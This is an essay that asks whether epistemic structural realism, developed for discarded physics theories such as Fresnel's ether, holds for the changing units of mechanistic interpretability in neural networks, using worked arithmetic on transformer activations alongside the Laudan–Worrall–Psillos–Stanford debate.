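# Does structure survive when interpretability methods change? A test of epistemic structural realism about neural network features

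## What a network is made of and how it can be divided

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by finding the parts inside it that produce its outputs. A neural network is a large calculation whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the steps the trained network follows, and its developers usually do not know what they are. Researchers therefore have to study the network after training, and to do so they need a unit of analysis, which is the kind of part a method divides the network into.

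Interpretability researchers have changed their minds several times since around 2013 about which unit to divide a network into. Similarly, successful theories in physics and chemistry have often given way to others that posit quite different things. Epistemic structural realism, one response to this pattern in the philosophy of science, holds that science gives knowledge of the world's structure but not of the nature of the things that have it. If the same holds for neural networks, the relations among the parts should survive a change of unit when the parts are replaced. Checking this requires some knowledge of what the parts are and a little arithmetic.

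### Inside a transformer layer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers a network computes along the way are its activations, which it computes anew for every input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

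Each layer adds something to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. A part of the network is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its own weights, and to "write" to it when it adds its result back in. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on measuring how uncertain language models are, still starts from this picture and treats the stream as the only channel between layers and between token positions.

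A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from token to token, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head computes proportions over that token and the earlier ones, then mixes their vectors in those proportions. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the head gives them proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture is (0.75, 0.25). The head then passes the mixture through its own weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. One set of weights determines the proportions, and a separate set determines what the head copies.

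The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, contains the neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron multiplies the stream's coordinates by its input weights and adds the results. A nonlinear function then turns this sum into the neuron's activation; the simplest such function replaces negative sums with zero. The activation scales the neuron's output weights.

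| Neuron | Input weights | Sum | Activation | Output weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 2), so the stream moves from (2, 1) to (5, 3). A real block does the same thing on a larger scale. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They also write that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and that the MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

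Researchers use the word "neuron" differently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for the values that come out of the nonlinear step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers have used, applies it to any single coordinate of any activation vector. The narrower sense is more useful here because the nonlinear step sets these values apart from other coordinates. If one rotates the whole residual stream, and rotates every set of weights that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network behaves exactly as before. The stream's first coordinate is therefore no more special than any other direction in the same space. Rotating the activations of an MLP block does change the network's behavior, because the nonlinear function acts on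 each neuron separately. This gives researchers some reason to expect that single neurons mean something, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Directions, subspaces and tables of similarity

A direction assigns a coefficient to each neuron in a layer, and the reading along that direction is the sum of the neurons' activations multiplied by their coefficients. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For activations 4 and −3, it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). Mueller and colleagues point out two drawbacks of using other directions. Their coefficients appear nowhere in the original network, so somebody has to find them with an outside tool, usually by training one. A layer also has infinitely many directions but a finite number of neurons, so it is impossible to try every direction one by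 one.

A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few directions. If three neurons have activations (3, 4, 2), the first two neurons span a plane, and the part of the activation in that plane is (3, 4, 0). The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) span the same plane, but the activation's coordinates along them are 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 4. So two researchers can agree on the subspace and disagree on which directions inside it are the parts.

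Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

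Now let three inputs, "cat", "dog" and "bank", produce the made-up activations (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3). Their pairwise cosine similarities form a table:

| | cat | dog | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| dog | 0.96 | 1 | −0.28 |
| bank | 0 | −0.28 | 1 |

A table of pairwise dot products is a Gram matrix. If each vector is first divided by its length, the dot products are cosine similarities and the Gram matrix is the table above. Rotating all three activations by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). This changes the first coordinates from 3, 4 and −4 to −4, −3 and −3, but every entry in the table stays the same. If the rows of a matrix V are the activations and R is a rotation, then (VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ, because a rotation times its transpose is the identity. The table is also three by three however many neurons the network has, so one can compare networks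 of different widths. It records relational geometry, the pattern of distances, angles or similarities among representations, regardless of which units carry them. Researchers also build such tables with a method's directions as the rows, and a table of directions can change while the table of inputs stays the same.

Rotation preserves angles, but other changes of coordinates may not. Doubling the first coordinate of every vector turns "cat" and "bank" into (6, 4) and (−8, 3), which are no longer at right angles. If every part of the network read from the stream linearly, one could adjust the weights to undo the stretching without changing the network's behaviour, so that behaviour could not determine what the angles are. A real transformer has a normalisation step that rescales each vector by its overall size before a block reads it, which interferes with this adjustment. Still, an angle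 that a researcher can measure does not necessarily affect the computation.

### Rebuilding an activation and removing a part

Any proposed set of parts has to add up to something like the original. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write this as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a fixed offset, each d a direction and each f the amount of that direction present on this input. Reconstruction means computing the right-hand side and comparing it with x. Take the offset as zero and the single direction (0.6, 0.8). It rebuilds the activation (3, 4) perfectly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). For (3, 5) the best it can do is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), which leaves an error of (−0.48, 0.36), with length 0.6. Whether an error of that size is serious depends on what the rest of the network does with the missing piece. Researchers therefore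 also put the rebuilt activation back into the network and see how much worse its predictions get.

There can be more than one perfect reconstruction. The two neurons rebuild (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which is also exact, and so is any weighted average of the two reconstructions. When a list has more directions than there are coordinates, the sum alone cannot determine how much of each direction to use, so a method needs another criterion, most often to use as few directions as possible.

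The other basic operation is ablation, which means removing a part, running the network again and seeing what changes. In the three-neuron block above, setting neuron C to zero leaves the stream at (2, 3) instead of (5, 3). If the score of some next word depended only on the first coordinate, that score would drop by 3. Because zero may be an unnatural value for the neuron, researchers often substitute its average over many inputs, or its value on one other input. If the average is 1, the stream ends at (3, 3) and the score drops by 2, so the measured importance of neuron C is a third smaller even though the network is the same. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a part can push the network into states that it never reaches in ordinary use, which weakens any conclusion about the part.

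Directions can be ablated too. Ablating (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 5) means subtracting the 5.8 units that lie along it, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36), the same remainder as before. Mueller and colleagues describe how, after an attention head is ablated, other heads sometimes make up for the missing one. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that the ablated part was idle.

### The units, in order

A unit that a method proposes as standing for one property of the input, or for one step of the computation, is a feature. The main candidates have come in roughly this order:

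- Neurons (about 2013): the unit is a single neuron, which researchers describe by the inputs that activate it most.
- Directions (about 2022): the unit is a weighted combination of neurons, on the hypothesis, called superposition, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.
- Sparse autoencoder features (2023): the unit is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that a second network learns in order to rebuild activations from a few entries at a time.
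- Transcoder features (2024): the unit is one entry in a similar dictionary, from a network that learns to imitate what a layer computes, from its input to its output.
- Weight components (about 2025): the unit is a simple piece of the weights themselves, and all the pieces together add up to the full set.
- Neurons again (2026): the unit is once more the single MLP neuron.

Practice is less orderly than this list. Researchers kept using older units after newer ones arrived, and some work with whole attention heads, with circuits (groups of parts that carry out a task together) or with the geometry of a whole layer's activity. The meaning of "feature" has also changed with the methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can mean a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a component of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement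 about the right level of analysis.

### Nothing is out of sight

That disagreement is odd, because anyone who has a network's weights can print them all, run any input and record every activation exactly, then change a number and run the input again. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) already noted that researchers had the complete connections and activity of artificial networks and still found it hard to say how and why they work. More measurement of the ordinary kind would not help much, because the parties can share every number and still disagree about how to group them.

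In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", a phrase that suggests there are joints to find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They observe that biologists explain the same animal through its organs, cells or molecules without treating one level as the real one, and that which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to do. Discussing their own method, Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They remain agnostic but lean towards the view that features have some existence beyond a single model.

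The arithmetic above partly supports Williams and colleagues, since several divisions can fit the same activation perfectly. But divisions that fit equally well may not be equally good, because they can lead to different predictions about the effect of removing a part, and an experiment can show that one prediction is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. The last of its five principles is to search for what stays invariant across conditions and implementations.

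When a new method changes the unit, several things could stay the same. Williams and colleagues separate a representation's vehicle, the internal part that carries the information, from its content, the property the information is about. A new method might replace every vehicle and still keep the same contents. It might instead keep the table of similarities or the effects of removing a part. Or it might keep only the raw activations that every method starts from, which would be much less interesting.

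## The argument from discarded theories and Worrall's reply, 1981 to today

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what survives when scientists give up a successful theory. The dispute is about scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, including what they claim about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Of the two main arguments, one supports realism and the other opposes it, and each is plausible on its own.

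### Success as evidence of truth

The main case for realism is the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, spelled out the reasoning before attacking it:

1. If a theory is approximately true, it will usually be successful.
2. If a theory's central terms refer to real things, it will usually be successful.
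3. Scientific theories are successful.
4. So, probably, they are approximately true and their central terms refer to real things.

Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has explained a wide range of things and led to predictions that came true. The argument that successful theories are at least roughly true is an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it has rained. If physicists were badly wrong about what light is, they would need extraordinary luck to keep predicting correctly how it behaves.

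Laudan answered with a list of twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the vital forces of physiology and spontaneous generation. Its examples from chemistry and physics include phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly give off), caloric (a fluid that supposedly makes things hot) and two kinds of ether. Laudan also guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms don't, but gave no count to support this.

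The theories on the list vary a lot in quality. Few people would put the four humours on a level with modern medicine, but the optical ether is a much harder case for realists. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium filling all of space, much as sound is a wave in air. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to the French Academy of Sciences. It implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This sounded absurd, but physicists looked for the spot and found it. Laudan remarks that this must count as a success if anything does.

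The argument from the list can be put like this:

1. Many past theories were successful.
2. According to present science, the central terms of these theories refer to nothing.
3. A theory whose central terms refer to nothing is not approximately true.
4. So theories can be successful without being approximately true, and success is poor evidence of truth.

According to the pessimistic induction, present theories are no different in kind from the discarded ones, so they are probably false too, and later scientists will replace them with theories that posit something else.

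That further step is the easier one to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a 2001 objection by Peter Lewis, who argued that the induction ignores how rare true theories may have been. If 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and all 20 succeed along with only 5% of the 980 false ones, then 49 false theories succeed. Successful false theories then outnumber successful true ones by more than two to one, even though success is a fairly good test of truth.

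The choice of examples is another weak point. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. This offers only limited reassurance, since nobody disputes that scientists accept current theories. Ludwig Fahrbach observed that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the usual examples of failure come from roughly the first 5% of all science ever done. Brad Wray replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1950 or 1890 and would have been wrong both times. The encyclopedia's entry responds that later scientists have better evidence, and so more justification for expecting their theories to last.

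But however many theories have survived, a realist still has to explain how a theory about a medium that doesn't exist led to the prediction of the bright spot. In 1982 the realists Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field plays the role physicists had assigned to the ether. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) that this defense gives up too much. If a term can refer successfully while nearly everything the theory claims about its object is false, then successful reference gives no reason to trust what today's theories claim about electrons or genes.

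### Fresnel's formulas under two theories

In his 1989 paper *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?*, John Worrall also started from Fresnel's ether, but he looked at the equations instead of the word "ether".

When light reaches a pane of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest goes in, changing direction as it does so. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r the corresponding angle inside the glass. Fresnel found two formulas for the amplitude of the reflected wave, that is, the size of its vibration, as a fraction of the incoming amplitude. Ignoring signs, they are:

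- sin(i − r) / sin(i + r), for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays
- tan(i − r) / tan(i + r), for light that vibrates within that plane

If light strikes glass with a refractive index of 1.5 at 30 degrees, the law of refraction gives sin r = sin 30° / 1.5 = 1/3, so r is about 19.47 degrees. The two angles differ by 10.53 degrees and add up to 49.47 degrees.

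| Direction of vibration | Calculation | Reflected amplitude | Reflected share of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the plane | 0.1827 / 0.7601 | 0.240 | 5.8% |
| Within the plane | 0.1859 / 1.1697 | 0.159 | 2.5% |

A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so squaring the amplitudes gives the last column. Ordinary daylight is an equal mixture of the two kinds, so the glass reflects about 4.2% of it.

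Fresnel got these formulas in the early 1820s by treating the ether as an elastic solid that shakes from side to side as light passes. Give the incoming wave an amplitude of 1, and call the reflected and transmitted amplitudes R and T. Fresnel assumed that the ether just outside the glass moves along the surface exactly as much as the ether just inside it, and that no energy is lost at the surface. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane, these assumptions become:

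1 + R = T

cos i × (1 − R²) = 1.5 × cos r × T²

The factor of 1.5 is there because Fresnel took the ether to be denser inside glass. Dividing the energy equation by the equation above it leaves

cos i × (1 − R) = 1.5 × cos r × T

At 30 degrees, cos i is 0.866 and cos r is 0.943. Substituting 1 + R for T gives 0.866 × (1 − R) = 1.414 × (1 + R), so R = −0.240. The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down.

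In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell developed a theory in which light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. Physicists now apply it without an ether that vibrates or has a density. The part of the electric field that runs along the surface has to match on both sides, which gives 1 + R = T. The part of the magnetic field that runs along the surface has to match too, which gives cos i × (1 − R) = 1.5 × cos r × T. Fresnel's assumptions led to the same equations, so the solution is the same. The formula for light vibrating within the plane follows from both theories in a similar way. Someone who believes in an elastic ether and someone who believes in fields will therefore both predict 0.240 and 0.159, and they can't find out which of them is right about what light is by measuring the reflected light.

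### What Worrall concluded

Worrall thought Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about how the vibrations are related. Something important carried over from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's, but "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains how this is meant to answer both arguments. Fresnel's success was no miracle, because his theory had the structure of light right, and the disappearance of the ether doesn't refute a realist who believed only in the structure.

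Worrall acknowledged that the idea was not new. In Paris in the 1890s, critics such as the literary editor Ferdinand Brunetière had declared science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré replied in 1900 with the example of Fresnel and Maxwell. He argued that the equations express real relations between things, while "motion" and "electric current" are just names for images that we substitute for the things themselves, which will always be hidden from us. Ludwig Boltzmann pointed out in 1901 that the historical record also threatens belief in equations, which is safe only if the equations stay the same from one theory to the next.

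Epistemic structural realism, which grew out of Worrall's paper, holds that we can know structure, meaning the relations among unobservable things, but not the nature of those things. Its defenders disagree about where this knowledge stops. Some think we can know the properties of things and how they are related, but not the individual things. Bertrand Russell thought in 1927 that we can know only the abstract pattern of the relations.

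Ontic structural realism is a claim about what exists rather than what we can know. In James Ladyman's original version, there are no objects behind the structure. Later versions are often milder, but Votsis (2012) finds in *How not to be a Realist* that they all reject at least one traditional claim about objects.

The structure that survives can be a set of relations between processes rather than an equation. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that burning, breathing and the rusting of metals were all the same kind of process, and that smelting a metal from its ore was the reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory got rid of phlogiston and held that a burning thing takes something in instead of giving something off. But it kept the grouping and still treated smelting as the reverse process. This is a good example for Worrall's side because chemists have completely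 abandoned phlogiston.

Fresnel's formulas are an unusually favourable case, however, because they passed into the later theory unchanged. Worrall conceded that this is rare. More often the old equations hold only as a limit, meaning that they are close to correct under certain conditions and wrong elsewhere. Isaac Newton's momentum is mass times velocity, mv. Albert Einstein's is mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed at which the Earth travels round the Sun, the two differ by five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, Einstein's value is 15% higher. Newton's equation therefore survives only as an approximation for speeds well below that of light, although Newton had meant it to apply at any speed.

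Laudan had argued, eight years before Worrall, that this sort of survival would not satisfy a realist. An old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if all its quantities also appear in the new one. Ether physicists had theories about the ether's density, fine structure and compressibility. No equation in relativity can approximate these, because relativity has no ether. According to Laudan, only "closet positivists" would be content to keep the mathematics and give up the entities. (A positivist, roughly, is someone who thinks science should stick to what we can observe.) Worrall in effect accepted Laudan's description of the history but denied that it was a disgrace. His reply works for the reflection formulas, but less well for the equations about the ether's density, which were also mathematics and did not survive.

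### The rival answer: working posits

In the early 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separately developed a different way to divide theories. Kitcher distinguishes a theory's working posits, which its explanations and predictions depend on, from those that apparently must exist if the theory is true. Psillos similarly separates the claims that contributed to a theory's success from the idle ones. On this view, a successful prediction supports only the claims that produced it, so a realist should expect the working parts to survive and can accept losing the rest. This position is usually called selective realism.

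Psillos applied this to caloric. The physicists who used the caloric theory believed that heat was a material fluid, but according to Psillos, their successful predictions needed only weaker assumptions about heat. If he is right, abandoning the fluid doesn't count against realism. He treated the ether differently, arguing that it did matter to Fresnel's success, but that its essential role was to carry light waves, which the electromagnetic field does now.

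Selective realists can believe in more than Worrall does, and the history of atoms suggests that they should. Around 1900 many physicists regarded atoms as a convenient fiction for deriving equations. Then Einstein and Jean Perrin showed how the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid could be explained and measured in terms of atoms. The doubters gradually accepted that atoms exist, which is more than accepting an equation. Poincaré was among them, though according to one historical study he still held that we know things only through their relations.

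Selective realists also object that an equation represents nothing by itself. The formula sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) is about light only because someone has interpreted i and r as angles of rays and the result as a ratio of amplitudes. *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, a paper in *Dialectica*, illustrates this with a ball thrown in the air. An equation describes the ball's path only given a space, a point of view to measure from and a list of the forces acting on the ball. The theory supplies all of these, and the next theory may supply different ones. The paper argues that Worrall shows the symbols are continuous from Fresnel to Maxwell, then assumes without argument that what they represent is continuous too. Psillos had earlier raised the possibility that scientists keep old equations only because it is practical.

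Some interpretation has to survive along with the formula, and in Fresnel's case much of it did. The angles are the same, there is still a wave with an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude still gives the energy. Physics also still includes energy conservation, which Fresnel used to derive the formula. Structural realists can count all this as structure, and many of them want more than bare mathematics. Ladyman, for example, includes relations that describe what would happen under different conditions. Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, and both the explanation and its predictions about what would happen if things were different still hold in Einstein's theory. Bare mathematics would also face Max Newman's 1928 objection that any large enough collection of things can be given any abstract structure. But once structure includes energy, waves and causes,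 it is hard to say how Worrall's position differs from Psillos's.

Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, uses the Fresnel case to defend a position between the two. He argues that a theory succeeds because it correctly identifies certain properties that more than one kind of underlying thing could have. The derivation above can be read this way, since it needs a quantity that matches along the surface and a balanced flow of energy, and both an elastic solid and a pair of fields can provide them. This position avoids the main fault of each rival because it neither relies on uninterpreted symbols alone nor requires the ether to exist.

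### The hindsight objection

Kyle Stanford's objection applies to everyone who answers the pessimistic induction by dividing theories into parts. We can easily call the elastic solid the idle part of Fresnel's theory today, because we know physicists dropped it. Stanford asks whether anyone could have identified it as idle at the time.

Stanford shows that some very good scientists defended exactly the parts of their theories that their successors abandoned. Maxwell wrote in 1873 that whenever energy travels from one body to another, a medium or substance must hold it on the way, so he considered a material ether essential. In the 1780s Lavoisier could hardly conceive of heat without a special fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that cells in different parts of the body must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they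 could not have turned out so different. In fact nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes. Stanford concludes that a realist needs a rule that scientists could have applied to the old theories before they were abandoned and can apply to current theories.

Three years later Stanford added an explanation of why selective realism looks so convincing. A realist uses present theory to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success. The two judgements are therefore bound to agree, even if success had nothing to do with truth.

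Psillos replied in 2009 that the two judgements can be made separately. One can first work out which of an old theory's assumptions led to its predictions, ignoring what replaced it, and then check whether those assumptions survived. Psillos's example is Mercury's orbit, which itself slowly rotates around the Sun. Newton's theory accounts for 531 arcseconds of this rotation per century through the pull of the other planets (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein accepted that figure and the law of attraction behind it before he had a new theory to judge them by, and then explained the rest of the rotation through the curvature of space-time.

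This shows that the two steps can be kept apart, but it is a rather easy example. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century, so Einstein knew where Newton's theory was failing. Maxwell had no comparable evidence of where the ether theory was failing.

Peter Vickers proposed a more usable rule in 2017, and Mario Alai defended it in 2021. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a claim doesn't deserve belief if it contributes to a derivation only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Fresnel's elastic solid fails this test because the derivation uses only the matching of amplitudes along the surface, the balance of energy and the factor of 1.5, and would work for anything that satisfied them. In principle, somebody could have noticed this in 1823, before Maxwell's theory, since the test requires only the derivation.

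Vickers noticed that the rule of always retreating to the weakest claim that still yields the prediction seems to leave only the bare mathematical structure, which would turn selective realism into structural realism. Alai denies that the rule leads there in every case. Others have looked for cases that the rule can't handle, and the dispute is still open. In 2021 Florian Boge proposed some from nuclear physics, and Dana Tulodziecki put forward the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

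Stanford argues that Worrall is no safer from the hindsight objection than Psillos, even though anyone can open a textbook and point to the equations. Stanford's example is Francis Galton's law of inheritance. In the 1890s Galton held that a person's two parents together contribute half of the inherited material, the four grandparents a quarter, the eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. The law still correctly predicts how certain traits are distributed, on average, in a population that breeds freely, but it is wrong as a description of inheritance. It gives each grandparent a sixteenth of the material, while each actually passes on about a quarter of a person's genes. So a formula can survive in the textbooks and keep making good predictions without describing the structure its inventor thought it described.

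Fresnel's formulas have held up better than Galton's law, because the amplitudes in them still belong to something that carries energy across the surface of the glass. But we know this from Maxwell's later theory, which is Stanford's point again. Someone deciding in 1850 which equations to believe would have had both Fresnel's reflection formulas and the equations for the elasticity of the ether. Even then, there was a reason to prefer the reflection formulas, since one could test them with a lamp and a piece of glass, whatever the ether was made of. But the more a structural realist relies on that reason, the closer they come to believing only what has been measured, and Worrall wanted to believe more than that.

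## Carrying the argument over to neural networks

People who bring neural networks into the realism debate usually treat the network as the theory. A network condenses a lot of data and makes predictions from it, so one can ask whether its success shows that it has captured something true about the world. One can also treat researchers' account of the network as the theory and the network as what it describes. Neurons and dictionary features then take the place of phlogiston and the ether, and changing the unit of analysis counts as changing the theory. Much of the existing work takes the first approach, so it is only indirectly relevant to what survives a change of unit.

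### Who has made the comparison

An early example is Hooker and Hooker's *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017). Neural networks predict well although nobody can interpret their internal states, and Hooker and Hooker suggest that one result might be "the triumph of anti-realism over realism". If a machine can predict successfully without making recognisable claims about what exists, predictive success doesn't seem to require true claims of that kind.

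In *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate*, the abstract of a talk, Votsis describes how both realists and anti-realists can find support in pruning, which means removing weights from a network, but doesn't side with either. Pruned networks can be less than 10 to 20% of the original size and about as accurate. An anti-realist can say that the original network was successful without being close to the truth, while a realist can say that it had a core of truth buried under needless complexity.

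Votsis's later *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (2025) comes closer to Worrall. In one of its examples, physicists gave up caloric, a supposed heat fluid, but kept the relation that a body expands when heat enters it because the pressure inside rises. That relation holds whether heat consists of caloric particles that repel each other or of ordinary particles moving faster. Votsis then compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers revise features. But "feature" here mostly means an input variable, and Votsis leaves neurons out because they are harder to compare with concepts. The paper is about which habits the two fields could borrow from each other, so it doesn't cover what survives when interpretability researchers switch units.

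Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asks which kind of structuralism machine learning researchers assume. Culcu classifies five papers by whether their authors treat neurons, features and weights as things in their own right or only as nodes in a web of relations, and by whether they describe structure as discovered or imposed. If they describe it as discovered, Culcu also asks whether they take it to be a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classifies three of the papers as structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions, and none as structural realism.

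But five papers is a small sample. If 30% of all such papers were structural realist, a random sample of five would still contain none about 17% of the time. This sample also wasn't random. Culcu narrowed 27 candidates to five, partly for lack of time and partly to keep papers a non-specialist could follow, and classified them alone. None of the five is a study in mechanistic interpretability. Even a perfect survey of what researchers assume wouldn't show whether they are right.

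Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, do treat accounts of networks as theories. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them, and they apply the no-miracles argument twice. They first argue that a network that predicts new data extremely well must contain representations that correspond to something in the world. They then argue that if an explanation of the network correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match how the network works. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as the variables of the computation.

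This is essentially the argument that Laudan attacked in 1981, and the same reply applies. A network's success may be a good reason to think that its computation has some variables, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the current method has found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves write that features are generally not neurons or weights, yet the two most recently proposed units are weight components and neurons.

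Hu and colleagues come closest to Worrall's reply, though they draw on neuroscience rather than the history of physics. Their fifth principle is that researchers who find something invariant should reconsider whether they chose the right unit. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. This resembles what Worrall said about light. But Hu and colleagues offer the principle as advice on method, not as an answer to the pessimistic induction, and they accept that reconsidering the original unit may end up supporting it.

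### The argument in premises

The pessimistic induction about units of analysis goes like this:

1. Methods that divide a network into some unit have been successful. They have led to correct predictions about what the network does, including what it does when someone changes or removes a unit.
2. Researchers later concluded that these units were not the parts the network computes with, and adopted others.
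3. So a method can succeed without having found the network's parts.
4. Current methods succeed in much the same way as the earlier ones.
5. So the units of current methods are probably not the network's parts either.

A structural realist accepts step 3 and continues:

6. Some relations that researchers found among the old units also hold among the new ones.
7. The old methods owed their success to those relations.
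8. The relations did not survive merely because the methods have something in common, such as the activations they start from.
9. So researchers have reason to believe in the relations they find now, even if they should doubt the units.

A selective realist would object to step 7. They would say the old methods succeeded because some of their units were right, and that those units should survive along with the relations. The two positions therefore make different predictions. If the units that contribute most to the methods' success keep reappearing, that favors selective realism. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report something like this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) they trained from different random starts.

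Step 8 matters more here than in physics. Even if physicists kept some old equations for convenience, experiments could still have refuted them. But two interpretability methods that both learn to rebuild the same activations will agree on a good deal whatever the network is like.

### How networks differ from the historical cases

Interpretability methods can mostly coexist, whereas chemists had to choose between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Hu and colleagues note that neurons, features, circuits and population geometry describe a network at different scales and do not exclude one another. A researcher can list a layer's neurons and also train an SAE on that layer without contradiction. Dropping a unit is therefore often just a change of tools, which refutes nothing. Later work can refute stronger claims, such as that each neuron stands for a single property, or that one particular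 dictionary is the one the network uses. Step 2 is plausible only for claims like these. The return of neurons in 2026 is another reason for caution, since chemists never went back to phlogiston.

The coexistence of old and new methods does make testing easier. Researchers can apply both to the same network and measure where they agree, whereas historians have to work with whatever the old theorists wrote down.

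There have also been very few changes, since the list of six units contains only five in about thirteen years. Even five clean replacements wouldn't establish much, because a field that replaced its unit only 55% of the time it had the chance would still produce five in a row about one time in twenty. The changes are also not independent. SAEs grew out of the hypothesis about directions, and transcoders are a variation on SAEs. Hu and colleagues describe a similar sequence in neuroscience, which moved from single selective cells to populations of cells and then to the way a population's activity develops over time. This adds a few cases, but the two fields have influenced each other. Researchers can also retrain one method from as many random starts as they like, though this compares the method only with itself.

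The remaining difference is that all the lowest-level facts about a network are available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers still have to posit features, because they can't tell from the weights alone which variables the computation uses. But whereas the ether turned out not to exist, even a mistaken SAE feature is a real direction in the layer, with a value on every input. Votsis observes that input features are measurable by definition, so it is unclear whether they can be empty in the way the concept of phlogiston was, although they can still measure something other than what people think. Likewise, an SAE feature may be a direction that the network doesn't use, or it may have the wrong description.

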